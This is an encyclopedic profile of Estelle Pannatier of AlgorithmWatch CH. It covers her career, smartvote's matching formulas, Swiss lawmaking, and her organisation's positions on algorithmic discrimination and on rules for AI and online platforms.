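# Estelle Pannatier: career and policy work at AlgorithmWatch CH

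## Who is Estelle Pannatier, and what did she do before joining AlgorithmWatch CH?

Estelle Pannatier is Senior Policy Manager at AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich organisation that researches algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) and campaigns for rules on their use. She gives interviews and talks and has co-written papers on these subjects. Before she joined in November 2022, she worked in public broadcasting, for the Swiss foreign ministry, for a website that helps people choose whom to vote for, and in education policy.

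Nearly everything public about those earlier years comes from one four-sentence paragraph, her undated staff biography at AlgorithmWatch CH, *Estelle Pannatier*. The Berlin sister organisation, AlgorithmWatch, carries the same text on its own page, *Estelle Pannatier*, and DINAcon 2025, a Swiss conference on digital sustainability, used a German version for its speaker page, *Estelle Pannatier*. The three pages amount to a single source, so their agreement confirms little. There is no particular reason to doubt the biography, but the public record does not give her university, her thesis, the dates or titles of her earlier jobs, the name of her employer in education policy, or her reasons for moving into digital-rights work.

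She holds a master's degree in political anthropology and communication and media sciences, so her training is in social science rather than law or a technical field. Political anthropology is the study of how people gain, use and resist power, often through long observation of a particular community or institution.

Before joining AlgorithmWatch CH, Estelle Pannatier worked for Swiss Radio and Television, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (Switzerland's foreign ministry) and the voting-advice site smartvote. The order of these jobs is not clear from her biography. It is also unclear which arm of the national public broadcaster she worked for. The German version of the biography has "Schweizer Radio und Fernsehen", the proper name of the German-language arm, SRF. But this could also be a translation of the English phrase, and the broadcaster has arms in the other national languages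 too.

### How smartvote matches voters with candidates

smartvote compares a voter's political views with those of the candidates and ranks the candidates by closeness. It is a project of Politools, a non-profit association, and has covered Swiss elections since 2003. For the federal elections of 2019 it produced more than two million voting recommendations, according to CCIF's *Élections fédérales 2023*, a guide from the Fribourg chamber of commerce.

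The number of candidates explains much of the demand. Peter (2023) reported in *Online guidance for voters ahead of the federal elections* that in 2019 more than 4,600 people competed for the 200 seats of the National Council, the lower chamber of Parliament, and over 200 more for the 46 seats of the Council of States. Swiss voters can also favour individual candidates and, in most cantons, mix names from different party lists, so knowing a party's programme is not enough to choose between candidates. Many voting-advice tools code the positions of the main parties, but smartvote asks the candidates themselves. The Australian National University (ANU) stressed this difference when it described the version that ran for Australian elections in 2019 and 2020.

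Pannatier worked for the platform. There is no record that she helped design its matching method, and the platform adopted its current method after she left.

Candidates must answer every question in a questionnaire to appear in the recommendations. Voters answer the same questions but may skip some, and any question they skip is left out of the calculation. smartvote's *Description de la méthode* (2026) explains how each answer is converted to a number between 0 and 100. On an ordinary policy question, such as whether to raise the retirement age, "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. There is no neutral answer, so the step from "rather yes" to "rather no" is 50 points, twice the step from "yes" to "rather yes". Statements of general principle, such as that everyone profits from a free market in the long run, have a seven-point scale with a midpoint. Questions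 on public spending have five answers, from a clear increase to a clear cut.

The software then measures the distance between the two sets of numbers. smartvote uses the "city block" distance, so called because someone walking through a grid of streets has to add up the blocks in each direction and can't cut across. Its own example compares one voter and one candidate on four questions:

| Question | Voter | Candidate | Difference |
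|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (100) | No (0) | 100 |
| 2 | Yes (100) | Rather no (25) | 75 |
| 3 | Yes (100) | Rather yes (75) | 25 |
| 4 | Yes (100) | Yes (100) | 0 |

The differences add up to 200. The largest possible total for four questions is 4 × 100 = 400. The two people are therefore at 200 / 400 = 50% of the maximum distance, and their match is 100% − 50% = 50%.

The voter and the candidate match at 50%, even though they gave the same answer to one question in four. smartvote's *Methodology for the Voting Advice / Matching*, written for a Tibetan edition of the tool, warns that a 70% match does not mean that a candidate answered 70% of the questions as the user did.

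Voters can also mark a question as important, which raises its weight from 1 to 2, or as unimportant, which lowers it to 0.5. smartvote's worked example leaves out these weights. Such measures usually multiply both the difference and the maximum for a question by its weight. If smartvote does the same, marking Question 1 as important would change the sum to 300 out of 500 and lower the match to 40%.

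Until 2025, the site used the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, according to smartvote's *Voting recommendation*. This method squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root. For the four answers above, the squares add up to 16,250, and the root is about 127.5. The maximum is the root of 4 × 10,000, or 200, so the match is roughly 36%, compared with 50% under the newer method.

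The choice of formula can change the ranking as well as the percentages. Suppose a voter answers "yes" to all four questions. Candidate A agrees fully on three and answers "no" on the fourth, while Candidate B answers "rather yes" on all four. Under the city-block method, both differ from the voter by 100 points in total and match at 75%. Under the Euclidean method, B still matches at 75% but A falls to 50%, because squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Whether one complete disagreement should weigh that heavily is a political judgement. Smartvote used the Euclidean method during Pannatier's time there.

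The site also draws a chart, the "smartspider", with eight axes for political aims such as a liberal economy. For each axis, the software adds up the points from the relevant questions, reversing them where a "no" supports the aim, and divides the total by the maximum. This calculation does not use the weights, so marking a question as important can change the ranking of candidates but not the chart.

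### From education policy to AlgorithmWatch CH

Pannatier's last documented work before AlgorithmWatch CH was in public policy on the digitalisation of education in Switzerland. That description fits many possible employers. The work could have concerned classroom equipment, the handling of pupils' data or the teaching of computing. The cantons, Switzerland's 26 member states, have the main responsibility for schools, but they also work together through joint bodies, and the federal government has its own duties in education.

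She joined AlgorithmWatch CH as Policy & Advocacy Manager in November 2022, according to the organisation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023). The organisation was then about two years old, and it grew from three staff to five by the end of that year. Her earliest talk on record was a free 45-minute online event on 2 February 2023, open to everyone, about the organisation's aims and current work. The University of Lausanne published the announcement.

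Her earlier jobs involved a voting-advice site and digital schooling. Both concern what happens when software enters public life, which is also her subject now, but this overlap doesn't establish why she took the jobs.

### What an algorithmic system is

An algorithm is a set of logical rules for processing data to reach a goal. The federal women's commission, EKF (2024), compares it to a cake recipe, in which the ingredients are the data, the instructions are the rules and the cake is the goal. Algorithms range from rules short enough for a person to write out by hand to models with billions of parameters, the internal numbers that a computer adjusts during training.

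In Pannatier's work, an algorithmic system is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whether it derives its rules from examples, as in machine learning, or follows rules that a programmer wrote. smartvote fits this definition because it produces a recommendation, even though people wrote all its rules and a voter could do the calculation by hand.

AlgorithmWatch CH works on cases with higher stakes. Its briefing on fundamental rights, *Quand les algorithmes et l'IA (co)décident* (2025), lists systems that screen job applications, assess creditworthiness, regulate access to schools and universities, forecast crime and reoffending, and look for benefit fraud. An earlier position paper, *Protection contre la discrimination algorithmique* (2023), adds systems that process tax returns, diagnose illness and estimate a refugee's chances on the labour market. The "(co)" in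 the briefing's title points to a common arrangement in which software produces only a score or a ranking, and a recruiter or an official makes the formal decision. If that person nearly always follows the score, there is little difference between recommending and deciding.

AlgorithmWatch CH prefers this vocabulary because it does not much like the term "artificial intelligence". Its annual report for 2022 explained that the term has no clear definition and that companies and governments both use it for their own purposes. The choice also matters in practice, because a law that covered only machine learning could miss a simple points formula that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, and the technique makes no difference to the person affected. But the broad definition also covers a great deal of harmless software, so anyone who bases rules on it needs a way to separate trivial uses from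 serious ones.

### How a Swiss law comes about

Most federal laws begin with the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, which can act on its own initiative or at Parliament's request. If both chambers adopt a motion, the government must prepare a bill or take some other measure. A postulate is weaker because it is only a request for an examination and a report.

In an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, which L'Orient Today's *Gender bias in AI* reprinted, Pannatier said the Federal Council was analysing the need for AI rules until the end of 2024. She added that existing laws already applied to AI.

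If the government decides to legislate, the responsible department writes a preliminary draft. For any important bill, the Federal Council then opens a consultation and invites the cantons, political parties and national associations to comment, normally for at least three months. Anyone else may also comment. The government publishes the replies but doesn't have to follow them. They still matter because they show early on who might oppose the finished law.

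The Federal Council then revises the draft and sends it to Parliament with an explanatory report called the dispatch. A committee of one chamber examines the bill first, and may hear outside experts, before the full chamber debates and amends it. The other chamber then does the same. Both must agree on an identical text, so the bill goes back and forth over the remaining differences, up to three times in each chamber. If they still disagree, a joint conference looks for a compromise. Even after Parliament passes the law, opponents can force a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its official publication.

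An organisation like AlgorithmWatch CH can try to influence the outcome at several of these points, and it was doing so before Pannatier arrived. In February 2022 Angela Müller, who became the organisation's director that November, gave expert evidence on online platforms and democracy to a National Council committee. In October 2022 AlgorithmWatch CH and other groups called on the Federal Council to regulate online platforms, when there was no draft to comment on. The cantons also make law, and the organisation had pressed the canton of Zurich for a public register of the algorithmic systems in its administration. By the end of 2022 it reported that Zurich would be the first canton to keep one.

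The Federal Council negotiates and signs international treaties, but an important treaty doesn't bind the country until Parliament has approved it and the government has ratified it. In March 2025, Switzerland signed the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament also has to pass any changes to Swiss statutes that the treaty requires, and voters can challenge those changes in a referendum, as with any other federal law.

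## What is her role at AlgorithmWatch CH, and how does she work with its leadership?

Pannatier works on policy at AlgorithmWatch CH alongside its director, Angela Müller. Both names appear on the organisation's papers *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), on rules for AI, and *Reglementation des plateformes* (2026), the French version of a paper on online platforms. No public document explains how the two divide the work, but the organisation's annual reports show what the policy job involves and some of what Müller does.

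### A small office with a larger sister in Berlin

Matthias Spielkamp and Lorenz Matzat, who had co-founded AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, helped found the Swiss association on 29 June 2020. In its launch notice, AlgorithmWatch pointed to Swiss federalism, which puts automated decision-making under many sets of rules. The association's first director, Anna Mätzener, left in October 2022.

The Swiss association has its own staff and accounts but shares some leaders with the Berlin organisation. Spielkamp runs the Berlin organisation, and the Swiss annual reports for 2022 and 2023 list him as president of the board. Müller directs the Zurich office and sits on the Berlin executive board. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* also lists her as one of three shareholders in the non-profit company behind the Berlin organisation, which had 26 employees and interns in June 2026.

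The Zurich team is much smaller, with six people on the undated staff list in AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources*: Müller, a deputy director, a researcher, a communications and campaigns manager, a finance and operations manager, and Pannatier. She is the only one with "policy" in her title. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Media resources* also shows a single policy post.

AlgorithmWatch CH set up an advisory council in November 2023, which gives the office outside contacts. The council began with ten unpaid members from research, politics, business and civil society, and it has no decision-making power. National Council member Min Li Marti was among the first ten, and AlgorithmWatch CH's *Beirat* lists another National Council member, Isabelle Chappuis.

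### From research to political demands

AlgorithmWatch CH calls its method evidence-based advocacy. Its staff or outside experts investigate how organisations use algorithmic systems, and the policy staff then turn the findings into demands.

AlgorithmWatch CH started a project on algorithms at work with the trade union syndicom in November 2022. Bettina Dürr, policy manager and researcher at AlgorithmWatch CH, ran it. During 2023 the project team interviewed people about the situation in Switzerland and commissioned a legal opinion from the University of St. Gallen. The opinion identified gaps in employees' right to a say when their employer introduces algorithmic systems. In November 2023 the two partners published demands meant to close some of these gaps. By the time AlgorithmWatch CH's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) came out, politicians had taken up some of the demands in parliamentary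 proposals.

In 2023, the organisation also asked every cantonal administration which algorithmic systems it used. The replies showed that the cantons themselves lacked an overview, and contributed to the Atlas of Automation, a free online database that had about 150 entries by the end of the year. AlgorithmWatch CH used the atlas to argue that the authorities and companies running these systems should publish such information themselves.

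Combining the two kinds of work lets a small group bring politicians facts that nobody else has collected. It also means the people who choose what to investigate already want regulation. Most of what is known about the campaigns' success comes from the organisation's own reports, which it also uses to thank donors and ask for money.

### Who pays for the work

The Migros Pioneer Fund, a funding programme of the Swiss retailer Migros, paid for the start-up phase and stopped its support at the end of 2023. The Mercator Foundation Switzerland began a three-year strategic grant in early 2023.

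The Mercator grant supports AlgorithmWatch CH's core activities rather than a single research project. The organisation said the money would help it build up its team and internal structures, broaden its funding base, and pay for advocacy, both in public and directly with politicians, officials and companies. Pannatier's work is this kind of advocacy, although no source shows which budget pays her salary. The announcement does not give the size of the grant.

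Other income in 2023 came from the EU research programme Horizon Europe, syndicom, private donors and fees. Total income rose from about 272,000 francs in 2021 to 384,000 in 2022 and 573,000 in 2023. Staff costs made up 87% of spending in 2023. The association's own capital at the end of 2023 was about 43,000 francs, enough for roughly one month of spending at that year's rate, so the jobs depended on funders continuing to pay. Müller and Spielkamp wrote that securing and diversifying the funding would be a priority for 2024. In AlgorithmWatch CH's *Revisionsbericht 2024* (2025), the auditor found nothing to suggest that the 2024 accounts broke Swiss law or the association's statutes.

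Stephanie Gygax, the deputy director, used to be responsible for the algorithmic systems portfolio at the Mercator Foundation, the main funder, where she looked for projects to support, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Stephanie Gygax (she/her)*. It is not clear whether she handled the grant to her later employer.

### Angela Müller

Müller has a doctorate in law from the University of Zurich, where she studied how human rights law applies across borders. She also studied political philosophy and ethics. AlgorithmWatch's *Angela Müller (she/her)* mentions her earlier post at the Swiss foreign ministry, where Pannatier also worked, though nothing suggests that they met there.

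The director joined AlgorithmWatch CH in March 2021 as head of policy and advocacy. She became director in the month Pannatier arrived, and at first she kept her policy job too. Pannatier therefore probably took over some of her day-to-day policy work while the director still led that area, though the organisation never described Pannatier's appointment that way.

Much of Müller's influence comes through expert bodies. She has given evidence to the Swiss Parliament, the Council of Europe and the German Bundestag. In October 2022, AlgorithmWatch CH's *Blog* announced that she had joined a Council of Europe working group on administrative law and AI, which later drafted recommendations for a handbook. A month later she took over Mätzener's seat in an expert group at the Federal Statistical Office. Separately from her job, she sits on the Federal Media Commission, which advises the government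 on the media.

### What the policy job involves

AlgorithmWatch CH listed two staff members, Pannatier and Müller, at the head of the policy chapter in its report for 2023. The chapter is the closest thing to a public description of Pannatier's job.

The organisation wrote position papers that year on discrimination, public administration, election campaigns, general-purpose AI, facial recognition and the workplace. It briefed politicians, sent mailings to members of Parliament before their sessions and helped host an evening for them. It gave expert evidence to committees and party groups of the National Council. It also proposed wording for the AI Convention and attended plenary meetings during the negotiations.

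The chapter credits almost all of this to the organisation as a whole and links only one task to a named person, a speech that Müller gave for the 30th anniversary of the Swiss data protection act. Müller is likewise the only staff member whom the chapter on publicity names for television and radio interviews, all with the German-language broadcaster SRF.

Both of Pannatier's known media interviews are with French-language outlets. In 2023, her first full year, AlgorithmWatch CH greatly expanded its contacts and press coverage in French-speaking Switzerland and began sending its newsletters in French. This suggests that she looks after that region, but no source confirms it. Any such split is not strict, since Müller gave a talk in Geneva in October 2022 and Pannatier has spoken at DINAcon, where the programme described her talk in German.

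The papers give little information about who wrote what. *Welche KI wollen wir?* lists both women's names and job titles under a short description of the organisation, without calling either an author. This suggests they were jointly responsible for the paper, but individual passages can't be attributed to either of them. AlgorithmWatch CH published its 2023 paper on algorithmic discrimination without naming anyone. Pannatier was on the policy staff at the time and may well have worked on it, but its position can only be attributed to the organisation.

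### Her job titles

Pannatier has had several titles since November 2022, in three languages.

| Date | Where | Title |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | AlgorithmWatch CH, annual report | Policy & Advocacy Managerin |
| February 2023 | UNIL (University of Lausanne), notice of a talk | Policy & Advocacy Manager |
| Before 2025 | English reprint of her *Le Temps* interview | Policy and Advocacy Officer |
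| November 2024 | AlgorithmWatch CH, paper on AI | Policy & Advocacy Managerin |
| 2025 | DINAcon speaker page, using a biography from AlgorithmWatch CH | Policy Managerin |
| 2026 | AlgorithmWatch CH, platform paper in French | Chargée de politique |
| Undated | AlgorithmWatch CH, staff biography | Senior Policy Manager |

Most of these differences probably do not mark a change of job. "Chargée de politique" means roughly "person responsible for policy", and a translator could render it as either "officer" or "manager". Translation does not explain why "advocacy" disappeared from her German title between November 2024 and DINAcon 2025. But nobody on the joint staff list has the word in their title, which suggests that the organisation stopped using it.

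The "Senior" in Pannatier's title most likely reflects a promotion, probably in 2025 or later, that hasn't been added to the staff list. The list gives her as Policy Manager but has two Senior Policy Managers in Berlin, so the organisation does distinguish between the two grades. There is no announcement to confirm the promotion.

### The appeal of September 2024

In September 2024, AlgorithmWatch CH handed the Federal Council an appeal whose main demand was to make protection against discrimination a priority in any future rules on AI. Supporters of the appeal included 45 organisations, more than 70 prominent people from research and business, and members of both chambers of Parliament from six parties.

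The appeal came while the Federal Council was still analysing the need for AI rules, when it could still affect which problems the draft would cover. A group that waits for the consultation can only react to the government's choices. Backing from six parties also made it harder to dismiss the demand as the project of one political camp.

An appeal of this kind has no legal force, and its effect is hard to measure because the government was already studying the subject. The organisation's 2023 campaign against the Swiss Federal Railways had a clearer result. AlgorithmWatch CH and the association Digitale Gesellschaft sent the railways an open letter on behalf of more than 17,000 people, protesting against plans to monitor station visitors and sort them by age and sex. The railways then dropped the plans. Unlike the appeal, which relied on the variety of its supporters, the campaign relied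 on their number and targeted one decision by one company.

Two months after the appeal, AlgorithmWatch CH repeated the demand and added specific measures in *Welche KI wollen wir?*, a paper Pannatier put her name to. The paper's account of the campaign mentions no individual staff members, and there is no evidence that she drafted the appeal, recruited its supporters or helped hand it over.

### Talks and interviews

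Pannatier has four public appearances on record, starting with the online talk in February 2023. She later gave *Le Temps* an interview on gender bias in AI, and in 2025 she spoke at DINAcon about AI and sustainability. She was also a guest on TechTalk, a podcast from Alp ICT, a network for the digital industry in French-speaking Switzerland.

The podcast episode has no date, but its page links to "X", the name that Twitter adopted in July 2023, so it probably came out after that. The programme was for small and medium-sized companies, whereas her organisation usually addresses politicians and officials. The conversation covered bias in AI development, the risks of automated decisions, and regulation. According to the episode description, AI is often more of a marketing label than a useful innovation, and Pannatier described companies' use of it as "hype". She encouraged listeners to be more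 critical and selective about the technology they adopt.

The true number of appearances is almost certainly higher. AlgorithmWatch CH, with a staff of around seven, counted 150 media mentions and about 60 events in 2023 alone, but named the speaker for only a few of them in its report. Müller remains the more visible of the two. In 2026 she spoke for the organisation in *Nous avons besoin d'une culture de la responsabilité*, an interview published by ISDH, Switzerland's national human rights institution.

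## What has she argued about algorithmic discrimination?

Pannatier gave her fullest account of algorithmic discrimination in the *Le Temps* interview about gender bias in AI. The English reprint in *L'Orient Today* is undated, but it came out for International Women's Day while the Council of Europe was still negotiating the AI Convention, so it probably dates from March 2024. In the interview, she thought the word "bias" was part of the problem.

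### Why she finds "bias" too narrow

Algorithmic bias usually means a systematic error that favours one group over another without justification. Pannatier called the notion "a bit reductive" because people tend to apply it only to the quality of a system's data. She argued that unfair results can also come from the criteria people build into a model and from the way an organisation uses the system.

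Her main example was recruitment. If a company has mostly had men in senior posts and trains hiring software on its own records, the software will reproduce that pattern unless someone corrects for it. That bias comes from the data, but the criteria people choose for sorting CVs can also be unfair, whatever the data looks like. For instance, a rule against career gaps would exclude many mothers.

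She added that even a technically "perfect" system can discriminate if people misuse it. AlgorithmWatch CH had given the example, in its 2023 position paper, of facial-recognition software that works equally well on every face but that operators use mainly to check people from ethnic minorities.

Her complaint applies more to everyday use of "algorithmic bias" than to academic use. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) use the term for problems in the data, the classification of people and the model itself. Still, the distinction matters in practice, because a company that has only cleaned its data may wrongly believe it has dealt with discrimination.

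Pannatier proposed three remedies. The people affected, and society as a whole, should know when and how such systems help make decisions about people. Organisations should carry out impact assessments on both the design and the use of a system. The law should protect people better against algorithmic discrimination, above all by making such discrimination easier to challenge. She also welcomed more diverse development teams, but did not think diversity could replace these checks.

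### The Facebook job advertisements

One of her two examples was a test in which Facebook showed a truck-driving job ad mostly to men and a childcare job ad mostly to women. She gave no figures, but *Automated discrimination*, the account of the experiment by AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, includes them.

The team advertised jobs in six occupations on Facebook and Google, in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. The only targeting it chose was a geographical area, which the platforms require. In Germany, Facebook showed the truck-driving advertisement to 4,864 men and 386 women (about 7% women), and the childcare advertisement to 258 men and 6,456 women (96% women). Both advertisements ran at the same time, so a difference in who was online can't explain the gap.

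Advertisers on these platforms bid against each other for users' attention. To make the bidding efficient, Facebook shows an advertisement to the people it expects to click on it. In a follow-up test in France, AlgorithmWatch changed the wording and the picture of a truck-driving advertisement, at one point replacing the truck with cosmetics. The picture had much more influence than the wording on whether men or women saw it. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote a 2019 study of the same problem in the United States, noticed that the gender split barely changed while an advertisement ran. This suggests that Facebook predicted the audience from the start, probably from past reactions to similar advertisements.

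The case supports Pannatier's point about causes. No advertiser had asked for men, and Facebook's records of past clicks may have been accurate. The problem arose because Facebook used those records to decide who would hear about a job.

The results for Google were much less clear. The gender differences between advertisements never exceeded 20 percentage points and followed no consistent pattern. In Germany, the advertisement that Google showed most to women was the one for truck driving. AlgorithmWatch had to set a maximum price per click on Google but not on Facebook, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Facebook also suspended all the Spanish advertisements and two of the Polish ones within hours.

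The experiment is more than three years old, so it can't show how Facebook distributes job ads today. A team led by University of Southern California researchers later found a similar pattern, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted on the web page *In the press*. Facebook showed ads for Domino's delivery drivers disproportionately to men, while women were more likely to see ads for shoppers at the grocery service Instacart.

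Pannatier told *Le Temps* that identifying discrimination often requires getting "inside the machine". AlgorithmWatch identified it without access to Facebook's code, by comparing results. But an individual job seeker can't make that comparison, so a woman who drives trucks has no way of knowing which vacancies Facebook didn't show her.

### The Austrian employment service

Her other example was a system that the Austrian public employment service, AMS, developed to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work. Pannatier said it took points away from women with dependants but not from men with dependants.

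The published model confirms this. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes a logistic regression, which adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score). In the paper's example, the model predicts whether someone will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. An Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, good health and a steady record of service jobs starts with a score of 0.10. The model subtracts 0.14 for women and another 0.15 for care duties, which it counts only for women.

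| Person, otherwise matching the starting point | Score | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman without care duties | 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.19 | 45% |

How these seven percentage points would have affected a woman depended on the thresholds. AMS planned to put people with a chance above 66% in a high group. People with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in two years would go in a low group. Everyone else would go in a middle group, which was to get the most support. Allhutter and colleagues report that AMS argued expensive programmes did little to improve the prospects of people in the high and low groups.

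A lower score could therefore sometimes have helped a woman. Suppose the man in the example comes from another EU country (+0.16), has completed an apprenticeship (+0.28) and works in production (+0.17). His score of 0.71 gives him a 67% chance and puts him in the high group, which gets less support than the middle group. A woman with the same profile and care duties would score 0.42, or 60%, and stay in the middle group. Near the lower threshold, the deduction would instead have reduced a woman's support, which was the danger Pannatier pointed to. The example equation covers only the seven-month forecast, so it doesn't show how many women would have lost support.

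AMS defended the different treatment of men and women as realistic, since its data showed that care duties hardly affected men's job prospects. Allhutter and colleagues replied that the forecasts also depended on what the designers had chosen to measure and on the aims of the employment service. Even if the forecast was accurate, AMS was not necessarily right to use it to ration help, because an employment service exists partly to improve the chances of people who are disadvantaged in the labour market.

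Pannatier described the system as one the employment service, AMS, had used, but it never got beyond testing. Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, before the planned national launch. AMS then had to delete the data and nearly everything it had developed, at a cost of about 2.5 million euros, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

The legal dispute lasted another five years. In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS because its advisers could overrule the software, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The case concerned data protection, so the ruling does not settle whether the scoring discriminated against women. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said AMS would not revive the project.

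### What the organisation proposed in 2023

AlgorithmWatch CH had already made a more detailed case in its September 2023 position paper, *Protection contre la discrimination algorithmique*. Pannatier's three remedies all appear there in some form.

Much of the argument rests on proxy variables, seemingly neutral data that stand in for a protected characteristic. A postcode can indicate social status or origin, and 30 years of work experience means an applicant is at least about 45. Removing gender from job applications may therefore achieve little, because software can find patterns in first names or hobbies instead. Car insurance may be a Swiss example. Ursula Schneider Schüttel, president of the Federal Commission against Racism, said that some insurers use AI-based models to charge young men more if their surname is not typically Swiss, according to Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination*.

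The organisation also warned of feedback loops, in which a system's results become the evidence for its next prediction. Suppose two districts have equally high crime, and each police patrol detects ten offences a week. If software sends three patrols to the northern district and one to the southern, police will record 30 offences in the north and 10 in the south. The figures then seem to justify sending even more patrols north.

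A single system can also harm a very large number of people. AlgorithmWatch CH cited the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authority wrongly ordered tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, to repay years of benefits.

Swiss law has three gaps, in the organisation's view:

- The ban on discrimination in Article 8 of the Federal Constitution binds the state but generally not private actors. The state has an indirect duty to prevent discrimination between private parties, but there is no general law against it. Yet private companies develop and use many of the systems that affect access to jobs, housing, credit and insurance.
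- The existing rules do not deal adequately with proxy variables, feedback loops and the scale of the possible harm.
- The law relies on identifiable victims who bring a case. People often don't know that a system has treated them worse than others, and those who do may lack the time or money to go to court.

AlgorithmWatch CH wanted a general ban that would also bind private actors and cover proxies and combinations of characteristics, such as gender and origin. It also wanted companies and authorities to carry out regular impact assessments and undergo standardised, independent audits. Public bodies would have to publish the results in a register.

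The organisation's most far-reaching demand was that the accused party bear the main burden of proving that it had not discriminated and had done everything possible to prevent unequal treatment. An audit could supply part of that evidence. The organisation also wanted affected people to be able to sue together and civil-society organisations to have a right to bring collective actions, which would spread the costs and help reveal patterns that can't be seen in a single case.

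### How the case compares with the 2025 legal opinion

In November 2025 the federal commissions for women's issues and against racism published a legal opinion with the same title as the organisation's paper. Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025), legal scholars at the universities of Basel and Zurich, wrote the opinion. They agreed that Swiss law gives too little protection and that a general equal-treatment law covering private actors would be the most complete solution. The opinion strongly supports the organisation's main demand, but it is not entirely independent, since it cites AlgorithmWatch CH and the commissions' job is to combat discrimination.

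The scholars found more protection in existing law than the 2023 paper might suggest. The Gender Equality Act already binds private employers, eases the burden of proof and, under certain conditions, lets equality organisations sue in their own name. Criminal law forbids refusing someone a publicly offered service because of their race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, including when the refusal relies on an algorithm. In 2005, a labour court in Lausanne found that an employer had discriminated by rejecting someone because of their dark skin. But whether these rules apply depends on the characteristic and the setting, and under several of them it is unclear whether a claim would succeed.

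In the opinion, Braun Binder and colleagues also take a different view of proxies, which AlgorithmWatch CH wanted to add to the ban. They argue that disadvantaging someone through a proxy already counts as direct discrimination, because otherwise anyone could get around the ban by replacing "origin" with a correlated variable. This matters because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court has so far recognised indirect discrimination only in gender cases. If courts accept this reading, the main difficulty will be proving the discrimination.

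Proving discrimination would usually require statistics from many cases, but the scholars point out that software can also be easier to test than a human recruiter. An investigator can submit fictitious applications and see whether the system recommends only men. AlgorithmWatch CH also accepted that algorithms could reduce the influence of prejudice, provided their designers make this an explicit aim.

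The scholars give a more mixed assessment of transparency, the first of Pannatier's remedies. The Swiss duty to inform people about automated decisions applies only if no human takes part, so it would not cover a system like the Austrian one, where advisers had the final say. The scholars support extending the duty for public bodies but doubt that it would be worth the cost for companies, since a notice alone protects nobody. They would rather let people who suspect discrimination demand the data and the logic behind a decision. The two commissions' *Recommandations* (2025), by contrast, propose that both the duty to inform and the right of access also cover partly automated decisions, with different obligations for public and private bodies.

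The case for repeated checks is stronger. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, even if the software only supports a human decision. But the law doesn't generally require the assessment to be repeated regularly, so it may miss discrimination that develops once the system is in use. The regular audits AlgorithmWatch CH wants would address this weakness.

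The scholars and the commissions are somewhat more cautious than the organisation about the burden of proof. They would require the complainant to make discrimination plausible before the other side had to disprove it, which gives companies some protection against unfounded claims. Both also support collective actions by specialist organisations.

### The objection from contractual freedom

A general ban would restrict contractual freedom, the right of people and companies to choose whom they deal with and on what terms. Braun Binder and colleagues accept that the interference would be considerable but think the importance of the problem justifies it. They do not estimate what compliance would cost. Neighbouring Germany and Austria have had general equal-treatment laws since the 2000s, so such a law is at least possible there.

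To limit the burden on companies, the scholars suggest that negligence could be enough for a court to order an end to discrimination, while compensation could require intent. This would protect companies from large claims for honest mistakes, but it would also leave many victims without compensation, since companies seldom build discriminatory systems on purpose.

If there is too little political support for a general law, Parliament could begin with areas such as employment or education. It could also add a ban on discrimination to the Data Protection Act, an amendment that would be easier to pass. The scholars warn that this could blur the purpose of the act and overburden the data protection commissioner. The commissions still recommend the amendment, alongside a general law.

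The Federal Council has so far preferred a narrower approach. In February 2025, it decided to apply the AI Convention mainly to the state. Interior Minister Elisabeth Baume-Schneider told Swissinfo that she took the scholars' recommendations seriously and that the government was working on a legal framework to close existing gaps. She did not commit the government to a general anti-discrimination law, which AlgorithmWatch CH had been demanding since 2023.

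## What rules has she called for on AI and online platforms?

The two papers that Pannatier signed with Angela Müller cover much more than discrimination. *Welche KI wollen wir?*, from November 2024, deals with AI in general, and the second paper, from February 2025, deals with social media and search engines. Each came out before the Federal Council published a draft law on its subject.

### Why not a single AI law?

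The 2024 paper aims to protect fundamental rights, defend democracy and make AI sustainable. AlgorithmWatch CH doubted that one "AI law" could achieve all three, because the problems belong to different areas of law. Hiring software raises questions of employment law, for example, while the power of a few large technology companies is partly a matter for competition law. The organisation wanted specific changes in each area, backed by general rules such as data protection and the ban on discrimination. Lawmakers would first check how far existing laws apply, then write new ones where those fall short.

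It also called for rules based on a system's effects rather than on a technical definition of AI, in line with its preference for the broader term "algorithmic system". Effects, however, are harder to establish than techniques. A company knows whether its product uses machine learning, but the product's effect on people's rights depends on who uses it and for what, and may only show up later. An effects-based law therefore relies heavily on good impact assessments.

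The organisation wanted Parliament to set the main requirements in law. It did not want the government to leave too much to technical standards bodies, which it considered opaque and dominated by industry.

### Present effects and future risks

Müller and Pannatier's *Which AI do we want?*, the English summary of the paper, begins by saying that AI already affects people and society, though people often speculate about the opportunities and challenges it may bring.

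The paper does not discuss catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes deaths on a huge scale or escapes human control. There is no record of Pannatier speaking about it either. The paper's opening shows what the organisation treats as urgent, but it does not show that she thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

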